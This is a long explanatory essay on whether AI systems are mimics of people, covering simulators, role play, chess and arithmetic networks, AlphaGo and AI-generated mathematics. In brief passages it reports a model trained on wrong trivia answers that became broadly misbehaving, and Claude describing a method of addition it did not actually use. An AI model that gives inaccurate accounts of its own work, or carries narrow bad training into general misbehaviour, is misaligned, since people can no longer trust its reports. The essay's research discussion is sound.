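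A model could also reach a human result by a method no human uses. Astral Codex Ten describes research by Anthropic on how Claude predicts line endings in text with a limited line width. A typist can see the margin, whereas Claude's activations represent the current position in the line and the expected line length along curves in a six-dimensional space, and the network compares the two in a way equivalent to rotating the curves. This is closer to emulation, because the line breaks match a typist's but the method doesn't.

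The same training loss can therefore produce both imitation and emulation, which supports the essay's view that prediction is an AI's job, not its species. The essay compares training to evolution, which shaped human brains for reproduction without making every thought about reproduction, so a monk can use his brain to choose celibacy. The same reasoning counts against Yudkowsky's title, because calling a model a predictor also describes its job.

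### Thinking by way of predicting people

Christiano suggests it is more useful to ask whether a model does its best thinking *in order to* predict what a person would write or *by* predicting what a person would write. One could ask a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, and then ask it to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people use. Those steps lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reason they lead people to them.

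In 2023 Christiano thought each method was better in some respects. He expected a sufficiently advanced model to have little use for human steps, but he expected AI to transform society well before that point. Reasoning models have since made written steps much more important. When such a model starts by imitating solutions that people wrote, it learns a way of working as well as a way of sounding. Later training with rewards makes it harder to say how much of the method is still human. The reviewer who objected to Yudkowsky's title also thought Yudkowsky's question, which was about models trained only on human text, had become academic by 2024 because of such additions to training.

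### Simulators

Yudkowsky's post denies that language models are imitators, and it ends by denying that they are simulators either. The term "simulator" comes from "Simulators" (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, janus compares a trained model to a law of physics. The same law governs how people and rocks move, but it is neither a person nor a rock. Similarly, the same weights can continue a surgeon's lecture or a child's diary. janus calls the model a simulator and the characters that appear in its text simulacra.

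On this account, it is misleading to say that a model imitates surgeons. The surgeon in the text resembles real surgeons, but the model doesn't, just as gravity doesn't resemble a falling apple. The comparison is helpful when people argue from one conversation about whether "the model" is honest or cruel. It is less helpful for explaining causes, because the model's weights came from human writing, whereas gravity didn't come from apples.

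One of the commenters quotes an article by Cleo Nardo, who thinks people use "GPT" for two things. One is the network, which takes a text and returns probabilities for the next token. The other is the process users see, in which a program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. "Predictor" describes the network well, and "simulator" describes the repeated process. Pretraining adjusts only the network's predictions on text that people wrote.

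That difference has practical consequences. Another commenter explains an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a model's own mistakes carry it away from the human text it learned from. If each token has a probability e of going wrong, the probability that n tokens are all right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets 1 percent of tokens wrong, a 100-token passage has only a 37 percent chance of containing no mistake. Errors can build up in the same way in behavioural cloning. A system that learned only from good drivers may drift towards the edge of the road, and its recordings contain few examples of how to steer back. But the formula assumes that mistakes are never corrected, and other commenters replied that a model can correct itself. Developers now train reasoning models on attempts the models generate themselves, which gives the models practice in recovering from mistakes.

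The factoring example also shows how the word "simulator" can mislead. A faithful simulation of the writer would choose two primes, write their product and then reveal the primes. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues, using a different hard-to-reverse calculation, that pretraining discourages choosing the primes first. The product in the training text is always the human writer's, and the product of primes the model chose would almost never match it. The model does better by spreading its probabilities over plausible digits. When it later writes its own list with very large numbers, it is likely to produce a random number and then fail to factor it.

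### Role play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates a similar lack of commitment with the game of 20 questions. A person answering the questions thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it. A chatbot instead gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If it has said that the object isn't alive and would fit in a pocket, the object could still be a coin, a key or a button, and the chatbot may not have settled on any of them. If a user replayed the game from an earlier point, the chatbot might end up with a different object.

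The same applies to the character the chatbot plays. At the start of a conversation, many characters would fit what it has written, and each reply rules some of them out. The paper describes these characters as in superposition, but it doesn't claim that the model contains an explicit representation of each one. The example applies less well to a system that can write private notes before it replies, because it could choose a key and record its choice.

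Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, uses role play to describe a chatbot's behaviour in ordinary psychological terms without taking them literally. A basic chatbot can be described as playing someone who believes that Paris is in France, even if it can't check claims against the world. The comparison with acting is limited, because an actress who plays Lady Macbeth knows that she isn't Lady Macbeth, whereas Shanahan's account doesn't require the model to know that it is playing a role.

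He also thinks the gap between role play and the real thing can narrow. If an assistant plays someone who sends emails and makes purchases, and really does both, he sees little difference between playing at intending to do these things and intending to do them. But he regards the same assistant's professed wish to survive as mere role play, because it has no body, personal history or memory of its own life to preserve. More lasting memory could weaken that reason. The word "mimic" may therefore suit some of an assistant's behaviour but not all of it, depending on what it would take to have the real trait.

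### The assistant as a selected persona

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic described how post-training might keep an assistant from becoming a different character in every conversation. In their account, the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Training on an example where the assistant politely declines to help with a burglary makes that reply more likely, and also makes the model more likely to respond as the kind of character who would give it.

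This could explain why training on a narrow task sometimes has broad effects. For example, training GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions made it behave badly in general. In human writing, people who knowingly give wrong answers tend to have other faults too, so if training selects a character who does this, the other faults may come with it. This explanation is plausible, but others could fit the same results. It also doesn't establish how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from the character and how much from other things the network learned.

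If the account is right, a pretrained model's probabilities reflect how a great many people write, whereas an assistant behaves like one fairly consistent character who never existed. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a way to measure the difference between being consistent and being humanlike using perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

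The researchers calculate a model's perplexity on what people wrote at a given point in a conversation, and again on what the model itself wrote there. Suppose the perplexity is 40 for the human replies and 4 for the model's own. Such a model predicts its character's replies well but real people's replies badly, so it would play its character consistently while imitating the people in that conversation poorly.

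### Copied falsehoods

In some cases, "imitation" is the best description of what a model does. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. One of the questions is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" Many people think it causes arthritis, though studies have found no good evidence that it does. The best model they tested answered truthfully 58 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for people.

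Lin and colleagues called such answers imitative falsehoods. A model could also have given them because it hadn't learned the correct answers. But larger models were generally less truthful on these questions, even though they did better on similar trivia questions that had no popular wrong answer. One would expect this pattern if the larger models had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly. The percentages are not a reliable guide to the models' answers in general, because the researchers chose many of the questions after seeing a version of GPT-3 get them wrong.

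These results describe models that had received little or no training as assistants. Developers now use post-training to reward truthful answers, and the questions have circulated online for years, so a high score today may partly reflect familiarity with the test. The 2021 models said that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis when someone asked them directly, but a current assistant will usually say that it doesn't. It can also write a convincing speech for an uncle who insists that it does. This makes it much like Yudkowsky's actress, who can predict a mistake without making it herself.

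### Style without ability

Models can also copy other models. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on answers written by ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the small models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the small models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that were well represented in the training examples. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, even to questions they couldn't answer correctly.

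The token-by-token loss helps explain this. ChatGPT's manner affects nearly every token of an answer, and a small model can learn it from a few thousand examples. Whether a date is right may affect only one token, and learning one date doesn't help with the next. The raters took the small model's manner as a sign of knowledge.

Imitation can pass on skill as well as style. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced with the help of its reasoning model R1, most of them with the reasoning written out. Learning to predict this text made the smaller models much better at mathematics. The steps in a worked solution can be reused on other problems, so a model that learns to predict the steps may also learn to solve those problems.

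## Can a system be a mimic when it does what no human has done?

DeepSeek's smaller models learned from solutions better than any they could have written, so they had something better than themselves to copy. Other systems have surpassed everyone they learned from, and a few have produced results that no person had. Whether these systems can be mimics depends on how they got ahead. Some people say they can't be, because there was nobody to copy, but a program can learn chess entirely from human examples and still play better than the people who provided them.

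### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose a chess position offers one good move and three bad ones. Each player in a group of weak players finds the good move 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks a bad one at random, so each bad move is played 20 percent of the time. A model that has learned to predict these players perfectly assigns the moves those same probabilities. A program that picks moves at random according to these probabilities plays as badly as the players did, but one that always picks the most likely move plays the good move every time.

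Developers control this choice with a setting called the temperature, τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p′ = p^(1/τ) / Σ p^(1/τ)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The good move's probability rises to 57 percent at a temperature of 0.5, 84 percent at 0.25, and 99.7 percent at 0.1.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Transcendence* (2024), using real games from the website Lichess. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. Like the chess networks in Karvonen's study, these received only the text of the games. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The networks' ratings come from 300 games each against Stockfish, and a network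 lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

Low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the way weak players often lose, playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a model that draws moves at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best of its experts, because its average score is the average of theirs.

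Averaging can also combine different people's strengths. Suppose one player always finds the best of four moves in the opening but moves at random in the endgame, and another does the reverse. A model trained equally on both players gives the best move a probability of 0.625 in either phase, and each of the other three moves 0.125. If it always takes the most likely move, it plays both phases perfectly, which neither player can do.

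The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. They found that the stronger group's moves varied less, which supports the suggestion without proving it. Averaging removes only the mistakes that people don't share. If 45 percent of players fall for the same tempting bad move and 40 percent find the good one, a model that always picks the most likely move will choose the bad one every time. Similarly, larger language models repeated the popular belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

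A network that beats its examples in this way is still copying them. It plays the good move because that was the most common move in the games it learned from, though no single player had played such moves consistently. A pianist who learned a piece from ten amateur recordings, each with different wrong notes, might play it without any, and we would still say she had copied the recordings. Zhang and colleagues warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

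### Familiar sums by unfamiliar methods

A network can also reach an ordinary result by a method that people don't use. The best-understood example is addition on a clock face, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to do this on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 30 makes 17. They showed it 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to answer the others correctly, which it couldn't have done from memory.

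By examining the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out the method:

1. The network turns each number a into an angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/113, and records the angle's sine and cosine. The whole number k sets how many times the 113 numbers wrap around the circle.
2. It combines the two numbers using a rule from school trigonometry, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching rule for sines.
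3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this for several values of k and adds up the results.

The last step is needed because a single circle may not separate the right answer from its neighbours. With k = 1, an answer off by one still scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one about −2. The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others.

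This network isn't a mimic, even though it was trained with the same kind of loss used to pretrain language models. Its examples came from the rules of arithmetic, and a program could have generated them. Like Schwitzgebel's calculator, it would give the same answers whatever people believed. So the loss formula alone can't make a system a mimic of people, because it also matters where the training answers came from.

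A network can also arrive at a familiar method without copying it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a network trained on clock-face multiplication converts it into addition. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴. Multiplying 6 by 4 means adding the exponents to get 3⁷, which is 3 on this clock. People multiplied in much the same way for centuries, using tables of logarithms and slide rules. The network was trained on neither, so its method resembles theirs only because both suit the problem.

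Language models are a harder case, because their training text includes many human explanations of arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the sum at about 92. A parallel path uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. The "6 plus 9" component was also active when the model predicted the year of a journal article from its volume number (1959 + 36 = 1995), so it isn't limited to problems written as arithmetic.

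When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do the sums without such guidance. If so, the explanation is a clear example of mimicry, but the calculation is not. A pupil's statement that she carried the 1 is decent evidence that she did. The model's explanation resembles hers because the model learned from explanations like hers, but it is a poor guide to how the model got its answer.

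Anthropic cautions that its research method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. The model's way of adding also isn't wholly foreign, since people sometimes estimate a total and check the last digit. But other research also finds unfamiliar arithmetic inside language models. A summary from IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes models that represent numbers along a helix and add by manipulating it. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, found an addition module that uses several circles at once, much like the clock-face network. To add 6 and 8, the module separately computes the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers.

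### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, began by copying people. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go by playing against itself. Schwitzgebel says AlphaGo isn't a mimic because it learned this way, but that reason applies to AlphaGo Zero, not to the original.

AlphaGo's developers at Google DeepMind first trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It predicted the human move 57 percent of the time. They then improved a copy of it through self-play, and trained another network on self-play games to estimate who would win. During a game, AlphaGo used these networks to guide a search through possible continuations. In their 2016 paper, David Silver and colleagues reported that the improved copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the human-trained network. But the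 human-trained network guided the search better, probably because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo astonished the commentators with move 37. DeepMind said that the network trained on human games had put the chance of a person playing it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo chose the move because its search and its estimates of who would win favoured it. A program that started by imitating people had therefore chosen a move partly in spite of what it had learned from them.

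AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues described in 2017, had the rules of Go but no human games. It started with random moves and improved by repeating a cycle. The network suggested moves, the search tried them out to see where they led, and training then pushed the network towards the moves that the search had favoured. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, the loss was:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

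Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's forecast of it, π(a) is the share of the search spent on move a, and p(a) is the probability that the network gave that move. The second half of the formula is the behavioural cloning loss, with the program's own search in place of the driver. An engineer could fairly say that the network learns to imitate the search, but it isn't imitating a person. The search is worth imitating because it looks further ahead than the network does alone.

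After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. For comparison, the developers trained a similar network on human games. That network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day, even though it was still worse at predicting professional players' moves.

Nobody could have told which program had copied people just by watching an opening. A 2021 study mentioned by Nanda and colleagues found that AlphaZero, a related program that learned chess by self-play, reinvented human opening theory during training. If AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero both played a standard corner sequence, AlphaGo could have copied it from people, but AlphaGo Zero would have found it independently.

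Since then, people have learned from the programs by copying them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. After programs surpassed them, the players made better decisions and departed from traditional moves more often.

### What does reinforcement learning add to a language model?

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, language models begin reinforcement learning after learning from an enormous amount of human text. Rewards may therefore create new abilities, or they may only make the model more reliable at using what it learned in pretraining.

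Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A made-up example shows why k, the number of attempts per problem, matters. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves an easy problem in 30 percent of attempts and a hard one in 2 percent. Afterwards, it solves the easy one in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the hard one. With one attempt per problem, its average success rate rises from 16 to 45 percent. With 200 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves the easy problem and has a 98 percent chance of solving the hard one, while the trained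 model still solves only the easy one.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in several families of models, on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the original models overtook them when given many. The original models could also already produce the successful solutions that the trained models found. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied mostly made good solutions more frequent, and sometimes narrowed the range of problems a model could solve.

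Later papers disputed how widely this holds. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a model can reach a correct number through faulty reasoning, and is more likely to do so when given hundreds of attempts. When they required the reasoning to be correct too, the models trained with rewards kept their advantage even with many attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It solved some puzzles that the original model had failed on every attempt.

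In a cleaner test, Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. The model could then handle longer combinations than it had practised. Training by prediction on the same kind of material did not have this effect. The experiment suggests that rewards can teach a model to combine skills it already has, though made-up string operations are much simpler than research.

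The phrase "already in the original model" also needs a limit on the number of attempts. A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts even a very poor one would eventually write any proof. If a solution turns up once in 200 attempts, it is reasonable to say that the model could already produce it. If it turns up once in a billion, that is true only in the sense that it is true of any language model.

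Even where Yue and colleagues are right, the trained model may be doing more than imitating people, since it was rewarded for correct answers rather than humanlike ones. Repeated selection can also produce large changes. Once a rare method has become common, the model can use it as a step in something harder, just as natural selection builds on small variations that it did not create.

### New results in mathematics

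The clearest cases of AI systems doing what nobody had done come from mathematics, where people can check whether a result is correct but can still be misled about whether it is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, had marked them "open" because he didn't know of those papers.

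In May 2026, OpenAI announced a result on Erdős's question of how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. An OpenAI model found better ones, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof drew on a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques solved other problems within days.

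Single successes are weak evidence of how often a model fails. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose the problems he considered the most difficult and interesting that remained, and a human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a leading journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other models settled none. Across further attempts with larger budgets, Astra settled five, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

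One of the five problems dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in such a set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best construction people had found, the largest number was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the fraction can be made as small as one likes, so the conjecture is false.

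The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. The checking program also compared the theorem with a trusted statement of the conjecture, so that a model couldn't succeed by proving something easier. Lean can't check whether a formal statement captures the question mathematicians care about. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes this point about ten earlier results from Astra, and adds that people also have to judge whether a result matters. Bloom reviewed the benchmark statements that a program had translated into Lean.

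On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 benchmark conjectures had been settled by the end of the month, many of them by these manuscripts.

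Some of the manuscripts have been checked more thoroughly than others. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version at the time of Techno-Science's report. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, and the mathematical community has not confirmed the most famous claims, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The collection as a whole is therefore weaker evidence than the results that a computer or outside experts have checked.

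### How much of a new proof comes from people?

Even a fully checked proof depends heavily on human work. People posed the benchmark's questions and wrote most of the library of definitions that the proofs use. The models could also search 476,000 mathematics papers. Astra disproved the 1931 conjecture with linear algebra, a standard subject. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of Astra's most exciting earlier results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The Decoder quotes Bloom as saying that such systems draw on more than a century of theory and learned from everything mathematicians have written.

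Adamczewski and Bloom warn that it is hard to measure how new a solution is, because a small change to a known method, missed by everyone, may be enough to solve a famous problem. On an early inspection, Astra's six successful attempts at another of the problems contained three different arguments, which is some evidence that it was not just reconstructing one hidden solution. But all three could be new combinations of familiar ideas, as much human mathematics is.

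A human mathematician also learns notation, techniques and standards of proof from other people. Gilestro objects when critics treat learning from data as disqualifying for a machine but not for a person. He asks them to say in advance what performance they would accept as more than mimicry, by a test they would also apply to people. Bloom's selection comes close to such a test, since he chose the problems before the models attempted them and judged them by what a human solution would be worth. A critic could reasonably ask for more, such as posing a question that other mathematicians find fruitful, but the benchmark doesn't measure that and many good mathematicians would not pass such a test either.

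### What could the original be?

A mimic can imitate somebody doing something he never did. An impressionist can have Winston Churchill complain about his broadband, using Churchill's growl and pauses for words Churchill never spoke. A mimic can also imitate a kind of person, as when a child plays at being a doctor with no particular doctor in mind. A model that writes up a new theorem could likewise be imitating mathematicians in general. It divides the argument into lemmas and introduces a step with "it suffices to show" because mathematicians write that way.

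That explains the proof's style but not its correctness. Resembling steps in published papers doesn't make a step follow from the one before it. In the benchmark, the models could test drafts in Lean and keep working until they had a valid proof or ran out of money or time. Lean would have rejected a step that looked right but was invalid, so the finished proof depended on logic much as a calculator's display depends on arithmetic. By Schwitzgebel and Pober's definition, this part of the performance is not mimicry, because its resemblance to human proofs doesn't explain why it works.

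"Imitation" may still be the right word for how the model found some of the steps. Mathematicians often try a technique because it worked on a similar problem, and a model can pick up that habit from their papers. It would then be copying a way of searching while producing something that nobody had found. Researchers would need evidence about Astra's internal workings to tell how much of its search was like this. They have such evidence for how a model adds 36 and 59, but nobody has published any for a research proof.

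The October manuscripts have not been formalised, so Lean cannot check them. A manuscript with a sign error can have the same lemmas, notation and confident tone as one without. Until somebody checks the argument, a reader who trusts it because it looks like a competent mathematician's work is judging it much as a bird judges an orange butterfly by its colour.

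## What follows from calling a system a mimic?

Polished prose is weak evidence of a valid proof if it comes from a system that learned to write like a mathematician. A chatbot's "I'm glad to help" is weak evidence of gladness for the same reason. Schwitzgebel and Pober generalise this thought in what they call the Mimicry Argument:

1. If something is a mimic, its resemblance to the original is not normally enough to show that it has the feature that the resemblance indicates in the original.
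2. An important class of AI systems mimic the signs of human consciousness.
3. Therefore the signs that normally justify calling a person conscious do not justify calling these systems conscious.

The second premise holds if developers matched a system's text to human text for readers who normally take such text as a sign of a conscious writer, even if nobody set out to imitate consciousness.

### Removing a reason for belief

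Bayes' rule makes the effect of the argument easier to see. If F is the feature in question, such as gladness, then

odds of F after the evidence = odds of F before × p(evidence | F) / p(evidence | no F)

Suppose a shop assistant says "I'm glad to help" 60 percent of the time when she is glad and 20 percent of the time when she isn't. Hearing the sentence triples the odds that she is glad. Now suppose developers have trained a chatbot to produce the sentence 95 percent of the time, whatever is going on inside it. Because the chatbot is equally likely to produce the sentence whether or not it is glad, hearing it doesn't change the odds. A customer who already thought the chatbot might be glad has no new reason to believe it or to deny it.

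Schwitzgebel and Pober accept this limit. They think their argument justifies scepticism or uncertainty about AI consciousness, and that a definite "no" would need further assumptions, which they don't defend. They also say a case for F could be restored by finding direct evidence of it, such as in the system's internal workings, or by showing that nothing could produce the behaviour without F, which would make the bottom of the fraction very small. For example, the obvious way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. A toy can delight a child by saying "hello" without understanding it, but a more demanding audience could force a mimic to acquire some of what it mimics.

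If aliens arrived in a spaceship and greeted us, Schwitzgebel and Pober would presume that the aliens were conscious, so their scepticism isn't a general suspicion of unfamiliar minds. They assume that such sophisticated behaviour has evolved at least a thousand times in the observable universe, and it would be strange luck if humans were the only ones, or nearly the only ones, whose behaviour came with experiences. They don't presume the same of a robot that greets us in the same way, because we know of another explanation for how it came to do so, rather than because it is made of silicon.

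The receiver is central to their definition of mimicry but seems to matter little to this argument. The network in the dictation program was not a mimic by that definition, because nobody was meant to read its sentences. But if an engineer generated text from it and found "I'm lonely", the sentence would be no better evidence of loneliness than the same sentence from a chatbot with the same weights, because human writing explains both. The inference therefore fails even for copying in the broadest sense, provided that the copying explains the feature without F.

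### From "not shown" to "absent"

Johannes Jaeger (2024) recommends replacing the phrase "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry" to stress that AI systems mimic intelligence without possessing it. Schwitzgebel and Pober, who cite this recommendation, agree that language models are mimics, but their definition allows a mimic to have the feature it mimics. Anyone who adopted the new name would therefore still have to argue separately that AI systems lack intelligence. The name would also be a poor one for the field as a whole, since AlphaGo Zero had no human games to mimic.

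The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as "agency without intelligence". In a 2023 paper he wrote that language models can process text with extraordinary success while "lacking any intelligence, understanding or cognitive ability". Jaeger's subtitle, by contrast, denies that artificial agents are "proper agents", so the two disagree at least verbally about which property is missing. Gilestro reconstructs Floridi's reasoning in three steps:

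1. Intelligence requires the processing of meanings.
2. Language models work statistically on the form of texts and not on their meaning.
3. Therefore language models lack intelligence, however sophisticated their behaviour.

Gilestro objects that once someone accepts the first two steps, no observation of a model's behaviour can affect the third. He adds that Floridi originally pointed to failures at simple mathematics and at the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. Systems have since overcome several of these failures, but the verdict has not changed.

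It can be legitimate to derive a conclusion from a definition. If a triangle needs three sides, a square is not a triangle, and no experiment will change that. The difficulty is in the second step, which is a claim about how models work. A model that tracks an Othello board it has never seen does more than record which symbols follow which, but whether it processes meaning depends on what "meaning" requires. Gilestro says he would withdraw the charge if Floridi or a defender specified what finding would show that a model engages with meaning. That is a fair demand, though Floridi's conclusion could still be true.

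### The mimicry trap

Gilestro regards Floridi's thesis as the most complete example of a wider pattern, the "mimicry trap". A critic starts out committed to the view that a certain kind of entity can't have some capacity. The entity then does something that would count as evidence of the capacity in anyone else. Finally, the critic redescribes what it did as imitation, simulation or memorised answers, so that the original view survives. Each of these steps can be reasonable by itself, but they become a trap when the critic would redescribe any possible evidence in the same way.

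He offers seven tests for recognising it:

| Test | Question for the critic | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What result would change your mind? | One is enough |
| Invisible absence | Is the missing quality something nobody could observe? | One is enough |
| Ontological precedence | Does your verdict follow from what the system is, whatever it does? | One is enough |
| Consistency | Would you judge a person by the same standard? | Part of a pattern |
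| Goal-post | Did you replace a criterion once a system had met it? | Part of a pattern |
| Mechanism | Do you object to how the system does the task rather than to what it achieves? | Part of a pattern |
| Contamination | Does learning from examples count against the system, though not against people? | Part of a pattern |

Each of the last four objections can be sound in a particular case, so they count only as a pattern. For example, if a model's training text contained the answers to an exam, its score on that exam is poor evidence of reasoning.

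Gilestro condenses the first three tests into one challenge. Suppose AI systems keep improving as they have over the past five years, until they match or exceed human experts on new problems and researchers find ever more sophisticated representations inside them. At what point would the critic concede that this is no longer mimicry? The critic has to answer by naming a test before seeing the results. It has to be a test that someone could run, and passing it would also have to count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.

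Gilestro's historical precedent is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who was writing accomplished poetry by her early teens. In 1772 Boston printers refused to publish her because they didn't believe an African woman could have written the poems. Eighteen prominent men, he says, questioned her and signed a statement that she was the author, which appeared in her book the following year. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion "has produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet". Others discounted her talent because she was educated, as though she had merely absorbed what she read.

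Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the mistake. The wrongs done to enslaved people have no equivalent in debates about language models, and he doesn't rest his case about AI on the analogy. The two cases also differ in what explanations are available. Wheatley was a human being who had learned to write poetry as other poets do, and any rival explanation Jefferson had for her poems would have applied equally to theirs. Pretraining, however, does offer a rival explanation of a chatbot's friendly remarks. The precedent shows that "mere imitation" can be a prejudice, but one still has to examine whether it is in each case.

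### Which arguments are in the trap?

The charge fits people who say a language model can't reason because it only predicts the next token, and who would say so whatever it did. Gilestro points out that one could equally argue brains can't reason because neurons only pass on electrical and chemical signals. The charge also fits anyone who dismisses every success as a memorised answer without checking for overlap with the training text.

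Another of Gilestro's examples is less convincing. Loru and colleagues (2025) compared how six language models and a group of non-experts judged the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97 percent of the time, while the people did no better than chance, yet Loru and colleagues described the models' performance as an illusion of knowledge that rested on word associations. Gilestro is right that they judged the two groups unequally. But researchers can test whether a model relies on word associations, for instance by changing an article's wording without changing the quality of its evidence. A critic who predicted the outcome of that test would not be in the trap.

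Schwitzgebel and Pober mostly escape the charge, although Gilestro does not discuss them. They would credit aliens with consciousness however they were built, so they don't rule out unfamiliar materials in advance. They base their argument on a system's training, which anyone can investigate, and they say it would no longer apply if developers trained models mainly through direct engagement with the world. They are more vulnerable because they don't name a finding that would settle whether an AI is conscious, and they doubt that any current argument for AI consciousness would win general agreement. But they attribute this to the state of consciousness science, which makes a confident denial just as hard to defend.

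Much of the apparent conflict arises because Gilestro writes about intelligence and they write about consciousness. Gilestro defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in many environments, especially new ones. By that definition, solving a wide range of new problems nearly amounts to being intelligent. Someone who "imitates" a person good at arithmetic and gets every new sum right is good at arithmetic. But a system could presumably say everything a glad person would say without being glad. One can therefore accept that a language model is intelligent in Gilestro's sense and still doubt what it writes about its feelings.

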